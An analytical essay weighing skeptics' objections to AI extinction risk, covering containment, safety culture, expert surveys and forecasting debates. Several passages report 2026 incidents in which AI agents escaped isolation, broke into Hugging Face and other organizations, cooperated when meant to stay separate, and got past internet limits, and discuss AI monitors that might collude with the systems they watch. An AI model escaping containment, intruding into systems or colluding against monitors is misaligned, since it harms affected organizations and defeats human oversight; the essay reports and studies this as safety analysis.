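In 2018, Harris thought that anyone building a system that might become superintelligent needed to keep it in a box, off the internet and away from financial markets and bank records. Yudkowsky said this wouldn't protect them from something significantly smarter, and most of their discussion was about how a machine might talk its way out.

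In the published accounts of the 2026 incidents, agents got out because their isolation was faulty or because staff had set up the tests incorrectly, not because they persuaded anyone to release them. Yudkowsky was right that boxes are less secure than their builders believe, but these were ordinary computer security failures. His game with mailing list members tested only whether someone playing an AI could talk a person into releasing it.

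Such failures are hard to avoid when companies run huge numbers of tests. Suppose that isolation holds in 999 out of every 1,000 tests. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 tests is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If only one escape in a hundred did serious harm, the chance of serious harm over the same 1,000 tests would be about 1 percent. A skeptic can fairly emphasize this number rather than the chance of an escape, since an escape is not in itself a catastrophe. But the 1-in-100 rate depends on the escaped system's abilities and goals, and it would rise with more capable machines even if the boxes stayed just as good.

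A much tighter box might hold. Yudkowsky acknowledged that in a very simple game such as tic-tac-toe, a person can work out every possible move and know what an opponent can't do. The possible outputs of a machine that can only answer yes or no are similarly limited, since twenty answers allow only about a million different messages. But few customers would pay for such a machine, and the companies are selling agents that browse the web, write code and use other people's software.

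At the March debate, Soares said that for years people had told him nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet. When he explained how things could still go wrong, they said nobody would be dumb enough to train an AI to run autonomously. (The museum's transcript credits the remark to Schmidt, but the speaker is plainly Soares.) Companies have since done both. They also tried to keep the July agents isolated and failed, which weakens any argument that they will be more careful with superintelligent AI than with these products.

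These incidents therefore answer the objection that we need not worry about AI because we can keep it in a box. Isolation is still a sensible precaution, and better engineering could have prevented several of the incidents, but leading companies have recently tried to contain AI and failed.

Schmidt has a different proposal, which resembles LeCun's idea of building a second machine to stop the first. He told Tyson that in the end "there will be AI that controls AI." A second system could watch far more activity than any human team, and might have caught the message board within hours. But in the July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately ended up cooperating, so a monitor would need to be different enough from the systems it watches that it wouldn't join them.

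### Software on a server

Tyson raised the objection about physical reach at the 2018 debate. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had pointed out that a useful machine needs sensors and moving parts as well as intelligence. Tyson agreed and said that software without the physical means to act is "just a box".

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that such software could look at a photograph and detect breast cancer. This shows that software can be useful without a body, but not that it can do anything without a person's help. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist on the same panel, gave the better example of programs that were already trading shares on Wall Street by themselves. He thought that if people put a smart AI on the internet and told it to make money, it would find a way. Graves had given Cegłowski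 much the same answer about Hawking's cat.

The 2026 incidents settle the simple version of this objection. The agents had no bodies, and the Hugging Face agents weren't supposed to have access to the outside world. They still broke into a real company, and Anthropic's models broke into three more organizations. Businesses, hospitals and governments run on connected computers, so an agent that can reach those computers can affect the world.

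But all of these were break-ins to computers, and controlling a server is very different from controlling factories, armies or food supplies. Soares answered this objection too, telling the March audience that nobody had to give humans guns to make them a dangerous species. If you left 10,000 naked humans on the savanna, he said, they would eventually work their way up to nuclear weapons.

Human history is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI could affect the world only through powers it was given in advance. It is a weaker guide to how fast an AI would gain power, because humans took many thousands of years to get from the savanna to the nuclear bomb, even with hands. Soares expects machines to be much faster because they think faster, and a machine would also start with everything people have already written down and built. But faster thinking doesn't speed up every step, such as pouring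 the concrete for a new factory.

The objection that software can't affect the physical world has been answered. It is still unclear how quickly a machine could turn access to computers into physical power, but that matters mainly for the strong claim. A machine could pose a serious risk without building its own factories, for example by attacking hospitals or power stations.

### The culture of safety

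According to Russell, Pinker argues that calling attention to the risks of AI is inappropriate because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate the serious ones. Greiner made a similar argument in 2018, saying that robots weren't going to hurt people because companies would have to scrap them or take them back, or somebody would get sued.

Russell first answers that this advanced culture of safety produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. Chernobyl is the weakest example, because international experts popularized the phrase "safety culture" when explaining what had been missing there, so Pinker could claim the accident as support. Fukushima is a better example because Japan is the sort of advanced society he had in mind. Global warming is better still, since emissions kept rising despite decades of warnings from scientists.

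Russell's main reply is that a culture of safety works because people point out what could go wrong and then look for ways to stop it. Pinker therefore relies on the activity he discourages. This refutes the claim that nobody should raise the alarm, but not the more modest claim that people will raise alarms and companies will respond. The events of 2026 are a fair test of that second claim.

#### Evidence that the culture works

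The companies behaved better than a cynic would expect, apparently without orders from any government. OpenAI published a technical report on an embarrassing attack, and METR published an independent one on the same day. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. Both companies stopped profitable work for weeks, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests.

Schmidt had predicted roughly this pattern at the March debate. He said developers can't test everything before release because new abilities emerge unexpectedly, so some models will do something wrong. The press would then pillory the company, and the company would fix the problem. He said the law and shareholders also restrain companies, and that shareholder value is "destroyed when all humans are dead".

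Many of the warnings also came from inside the companies, as Russell would want. According to Common Dreams, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown.

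#### Evidence against it

On the other hand, the victim, Hugging Face, discovered the attack, which OpenAI had missed despite its culture of safety. At the March debate, Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, complained of this pattern, in which outsiders discover what is wrong and tell a company that could have run the experiments itself.

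She also doubted that the fixes work. After researchers showed that Facebook's advertising system discriminated in housing, the company promised to correct it, but a few months later her students found that the new version was worse. Schmidt reasonably objected that she was talking about social media and he was talking about language models. But OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, and a training agent still got past its internet limits in September, though the company caught this one within days.

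The pauses were also voluntary, so they last only as long as the company thinks they should. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it decides when that is. Amodei admits in his essay that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Coxon described companies that are worried but afraid to slow down because a rival might not. A company that pauses alone loses ground, so the pauses of 2026 are admirable but may not be repeated.

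Warnings from senior people kept coming in the following weeks. Late in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and that avoiding this probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that members of Congress responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development. No law required one, and Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, said it couldn't wait until 2027.

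#### Learning from accidents

In Schmidt's account, companies improve their systems by releasing them and fixing the problems that appear. Airlines became safe the same way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. Soares agreed with Schmidt that developers can't test everything in advance, but said that finding problems after release is fine only while the systems are "a lot dumber than the humans", and not if companies keep making them smarter.

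Both of them could be right about their own cases. People could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because everyone survived it and investigators could read the messages afterwards. Pinker's confidence will look reasonable if the first serious accident with a superintelligence is also like that. But a culture that improves by repairing its mistakes won't be able to repair this one if people can't recover from it.

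Soares compared AI developers to engineers building a nuclear plant in someone's town. When asked about the risk of a meltdown, the engineers say that one team is trying to learn what is happening inside the reactor and another is measuring whether it is currently exploding. The comparison is a caricature, because developers also train their models to behave well and restrict what they can do. But it describes a real difference from nuclear power, where engineers understood the physics of the reactor before they built it.

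Russell partly answers Pinker's objection. He is right that a culture of safety needs people to raise alarms, so it can't be a reason for them to keep quiet. That culture does exist, and in 2026 it led to disclosures, investigations and expensive delays, but it has usually responded to accidents after the damage was done. This record supports the view that extinction is far from certain much better than the view that the risk will take care of itself.

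## Forecasts and surveys: how far off, how worried, and who changed their mind

Many skeptics think superintelligence is so far off that there will be plenty of time to learn from small accidents. Others say that the people who know most about AI aren't worried, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. These objections are easier to check than claims about a machine's motives, because people can compare forecasts with what happened, poll researchers and run experiments with members of the public.

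### How far off researchers think it is

Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. Russell's asteroid analogy shows that a distant danger can need early work, but not whether Ng was right that this one is distant. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when there will be an even chance of what it calls high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024.

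The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest revision came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Good forecasters should move a date earlier about as often as later, so three earlier dates in a row suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. That doesn't mean the next date will be earlier too.

Ng's comparison to crowding on Mars was a poor description of what his colleagues expected even in 2016, since 45 years is much sooner than anyone expects Mars to be crowded. An even chance is also too high a threshold for taking a danger seriously, since people prepare for floods that are far less likely. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which makes the comparison even less accurate now.

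A milder version of the objection is easier to defend. In the latest survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The even-odds date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task, so worried people and skeptics can cite very different dates from the same survey. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

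High-level machine intelligence is also distinct from superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the typical respondent thought it 60 percent likely that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. So a researcher could expect human-level machines in the 2040s and superintelligence in the 2070s. The typical respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

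The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, keeps a standing panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. These executives know more about unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism.

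### Pinker, Aaronson and the end of the decade

The 2022 exchange between Pinker and Aaronson was mainly about whether developers could reach human-level ability by making language models bigger. Pinker was awed by how well GPT-3, then the best model on the market, could continue a piece of text, and he admitted that it had refuted his intuitions. But he thought people use language mainly to express and understand intentions, which GPT-3 had no way to represent. He said this was why nobody used it to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off how well it could fake them.

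People now use language models for all three. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that companies have set up AI agents that answer email, edit documents and negotiate with suppliers, though the agents still make mistakes. Lawyers began using chatbots for briefs almost at once, and in June 2023 a New York judge fined two of them $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Pinker was wrong about what people would use these systems for, but the fake cases were the sort of mistake he had in mind.

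Pinker had a stronger argument about science. Aaronson had asked him to imagine Einstein sped up a thousandfold, and Pinker replied that speed hardly helps with an exponential search. If a theory is a string of yes-or-no choices, every extra choice doubles the number of candidates, so knowing where to look matters more than speed. A search a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten choices longer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

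Aaronson answered in the comments that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson had imagined speeding up a machine that already had Einstein's talent for knowing where to look. His reply works, because a simulated Einstein would find relativity by the same shortcuts as the real one. Pinker's other point, which he had also made to Russell, is harder to answer. However fast the scientists think, the physical world limits how quickly experiments produce data.

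Pinker's bottleneck applies least to mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Aaronson expected to learn by the end of the decade, among other things, whether scaled-up models could "generate original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Models already seem able to generate original proofs, but progress in fields that depend on slow experiments would be a better test of Pinker's argument.

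Pinker also argued that people don't learn language the way GPT-3 does. He is probably right, and nothing since 2022 has undermined the claim. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he calculated was 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child talks well by age three. Hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up speech from television, so children evidently need a social setting, which GPT-3 didn't have. But a machine can be dangerous without thinking as people do, and Pinker himself said that airplanes needn't fly like birds.

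Aaronson had also forecast badly, and said in a comment reprinted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known the thesis, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers had as many cycles as a brain, but he thought it one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He reasoned that somebody would still have to work out what to do with the cycles, and that might take centuries or millennia.

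This gave him some sympathy with people who hadn't yet changed their minds. He described two ways to respond to something new and fast-growing, named after two months of the pandemic. In "February 2020 mode", a sensible person looks for the flaw in an absurd extrapolation. In "March 2020 mode", the same person sees that the extrapolation is right and asks why nobody prepared. He thought February mode was often better for outsiders, as it had been with Y2K, and placed himself at about February 26. He was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

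### Marcus, Alexander and the dry cleaner

Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander had a more concrete version of this argument. Marcus had told GPT-2 that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "my mom's house". Alexander tried similar questions on GPT-3, which got most of them right. He predicted that bigger models would also avoid the mistakes Marcus and Ernest Davis had since found in GPT-3. For example, when a story had someone pour a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drink it, GPT-3 continued it with the drinker dying.

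Marcus replied that fixing a list of mistakes doesn't fix their cause. He and Davis thought the systems had no model of the world, and that an astronomical amount of training text could at best make up for that lack. On this view, critics would find new blunders in every new system.

Alexander was right about the blunders on the list, which a current chatbot would hardly ever make, but new ones turned up, as Marcus had predicted. For example, models that won gold medals at the mathematics olympiad misread a clock half the time. The two predictions are compatible, which is one reason both men could still feel that events had confirmed them. But they imply different things about danger. If the blunders keep getting rarer and stranger, a model can be good enough to do great harm long before it stops making them.

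Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and in November 2024 he claimed vindication when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged a debate about the limits of scaling. AI systems have kept improving since then, though partly because developers added reinforcement learning and the use of outside software. Pinker originally asked whether larger models would be enough or whether developers would also need other mechanisms. Because developers enlarged their models and added other mechanisms at the same time, it is unclear how far size alone would have gone.

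Marcus also listed things AI would not be able to do by 2029 and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on the list. It included following a film or a novel as a person does, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layman's description, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The proofs now look closest, and the kitchen, which needs a robot, is probably furthest off. It would have helped if more people in this dispute had written such lists. Aaronson noticed that Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities were much closer together than their rhetoric suggested.

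People who doubt fast progress can still point to the 2098 date and the panel's 2050. They can also argue, as many researchers do, that present methods lack something essential. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 52 percent thought artificial general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. But 22 percent thought it already existed, and only 4 percent thought it impossible. A poll that small doesn't prove much, but it suggests that researchers disagree even about whether artificial general intelligence already exists.

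This partly answers the timing objection. Ng's version of it fails because the dates researchers forecast are within the lifetimes of most people now alive. But a skeptic can still reasonably believe that superintelligence is decades away, which would count against the strong claim.

### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had polled 193 fellows of the main American AI society, people with long records in the field, and 80 had replied. He asked a single question, given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

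| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Nobody had asked the fellows whether superintelligence would be a threat. Etzioni regarded 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he inferred that they weren't worried. Russell, one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", was surprised to be counted as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

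This refutes Etzioni's inference. Their own evidence was less solid. They cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, which did ask how human-level AI would turn out. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 replied, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

In his response, which the magazine printed underneath, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "not worried", and said only that "time will tell".

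### What the larger surveys found

AI Impacts did ask about the threat, and on a far larger scale. Since 2022, its surveys have included a question on the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 survey had only a looser question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example.

| Survey | Researchers who replied | Response rate | Median chance of catastrophe |
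|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | 10% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high numbers. In 2023 the mean was 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who saw this version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, it was 18.3 percent. Portfolio reports that, across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance.

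A result from AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests how rough these numbers are. The median estimate was 5 percent for catastrophe from any cause, but 10 percent among respondents who were asked a narrower question, about catastrophe from people's inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least some respondents must have been reacting to the wording.

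#### Who replies

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't take part, and critics suspect that the worried ones were more likely to reply. The arithmetic shows why this matters. Among all the researchers invited, the share who would give at least a 10 percent chance is

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × (the share among those who didn't reply).

The total is about 28 percent if just a quarter of the people who ignored the email would say so, and about 5 percent if none would. So the result depends mostly on whether those people resemble the ones who answered.

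Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, has reasons to think the results don't come from committed worriers being more likely to respond. She explains in *FAQ* that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress and that respondents are paid. About 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

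There are biases in the other direction too. Women replied less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, but they tended to be more worried. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead that asking the question this way itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace also addresses the worry that people unused to probabilities may say 5 percent when they mean something tiny. Professional forecasters do give lower numbers. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent, and forecasters with the best track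 records put it at about 0.4 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also reports the 3 percent figure. Both tournament figures are for extinction alone, so they should be somewhat lower than AI Impacts' numbers.

#### What people say unprompted

The survey result that helps skeptics most comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. By Grace's account the response rate was 4 percent, so the survey has the same weakness as hers, but worse. Still, its result doesn't conflict with hers. Somebody can think there is a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe and still spend most days worrying about misinformation, just as people who know they might die in a car crash mostly think about where they are driving.

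AI Impacts' own respondents had similar priorities. In the latest survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Another 34 percent felt most optimistic about the next five years if AI develops faster than now, and an equal share if it develops more slowly.

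Employees of the leading companies often give much higher numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two larger estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

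These striking numbers come from well-informed people, but the speakers were not a random sample. Irving was talking to Palisade Research, which published interviews with twelve current and former employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's admission that it approached people through its contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. Selection can make a large difference to such estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 50 percent before anyone had spoken, ten times the 2023 median among AI researchers.

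The surveys are still enough to answer the claim that experts aren't worried. Thousands of researchers have said that they see a real chance of catastrophe, and no plausible correction for bias would reduce them to a small fringe. But their estimates don't measure the danger. Over eight years, the same community moved its date for human-level AI by nineteen years, and it has even less to go on in estimating whether such an AI would kill everyone. Training models gives researchers no special practice at forecasting what a society will do with them. A median of 10 percent among people who mostly answered in a few seconds is good evidence that the question is open, but poor evidence that the right answer is 10 percent rather than 1 or 40.

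### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Pinker ended his 2022 exchange by listing dangers that he called "not conjectural", such as mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems built to deceive. He feared that people were devoting great intellectual talent to a vague idea when these dangers needed specific remedies, as falls and fires do. Cegłowski had made a similar complaint. MIRI replied that collecting data ethically is a separate question, which is true but doesn't address the complaint about which problems get attention.

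The economist Daron Acemoglu made the same complaint in the Washington Post in 2021, and Alexander wrote two blog posts in response. He argued that nobody says we should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about today's smaller wars instead of nuclear war. Worrying about one usually makes people more interested in the other. He concluded that people who say this about AI must already have decided that the long-term risk isn't real, and that they should argue for that directly.

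Many of his readers thought that people say such things all the time. One recalled articles from early 2020 that told people not to panic about a new disease with a few thousand cases because they should worry about the flu, which turned out to be bad advice. Another pointed out that some attention really is scarce. When the Senate debates one bill, it has less time for others, while philosophy students talking at three in the morning have no such limit.

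In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how warnings about existential risk from AI affect public concern. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it is already causing, or praised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

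People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

The objection that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms is the only one in this dispute that has been tested in a large randomized experiment. Extinction headlines did not make people less worried about present harms. But participants read only a few headlines, not years of coverage, and the experiment did not test whether the warnings divert scarce resources. People can stay just as worried about algorithmic bias while a legislature devotes its only hearing on AI to extinction. Research money might shift from one problem to the other, or concern about both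 might bring in new money. An experiment on headlines can't show which happens, so the objection is only partly answered.

### Did argument move anyone?

In 2016 Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk persuade people. He randomly assigned readers of Slate Star Codex to one of several introductory essays, surveyed their opinions, and surveyed them again about a month later. The essays seem to have made readers somewhat more concerned, and part of the effect remained at the second survey. But his readers already liked long arguments, and many must have read arguments about AI risk before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good essay can slightly shift the views of an interested reader than that it could change the mind of a skeptic like Pinker.

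The Forecasting Research Institute made a much more serious attempt, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or its risks, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. They spent about eight weeks reading, discussing the risks, questioning each other and trying to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

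At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much toward the other. In odds, 20 percent is 1 to 4 and 0.12 percent is about 1 to 830, so to reach the concerned group's estimate, a skeptic would need evidence around 200 times more likely to appear if such a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

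They found some questions whose answers would matter to both sides. One of the best was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about one point of the twenty-point gap, on average. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40. Much of the disagreement was about how soon such a disaster could happen and how quickly the world changes in general.

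Careful argument between well-informed people hardly moved either side. The disagreement therefore can't come mainly from one group not having heard the other's case, an assumption behind many of the written replies. It may come from different habits of judgment. Superforecasters tend to take the outside view, and have won tournaments that way, while specialists tend to take the inside view. Tournament results don't show who is right here, because tournament questions resolve within months or a few years and many of them resemble earlier questions.

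Tyson changed his mind after hearing one podcast, but Aaronson seems to have changed his more because of what the models could do than because of anything MIRI wrote.

The best-known skeptic to change his mind is Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In June 2022 he published some of GPT-3's answers in The Economist to show how clueless it was. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date in October 2016. He sided with Pinker in the emails that led to the debate on Aaronson's blog, more struck by AI's blunders than by its abilities. A year after the article, when GPT-4 had come out, he said in an interview that some of his deepest beliefs about the mind were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He imagined people becoming as insignificant compared with AI as cockroaches are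 compared with people.

Hofstadter's reversal was less complete than it sounds. Aaronson noted in June 2022 that Hofstadter, unlike the others on his side, was already terrified of what such systems would become. He had long dreaded that machines might one day match human minds by what he saw as shallow means, and in 2023 he gave up only the belief that this day was far off. The proponents' replies had not persuaded him. He changed his mind after a newer machine did better than the one that had given silly answers to his silly questions. His fear was more about human dignity than about an AI turning the world into paper clips.
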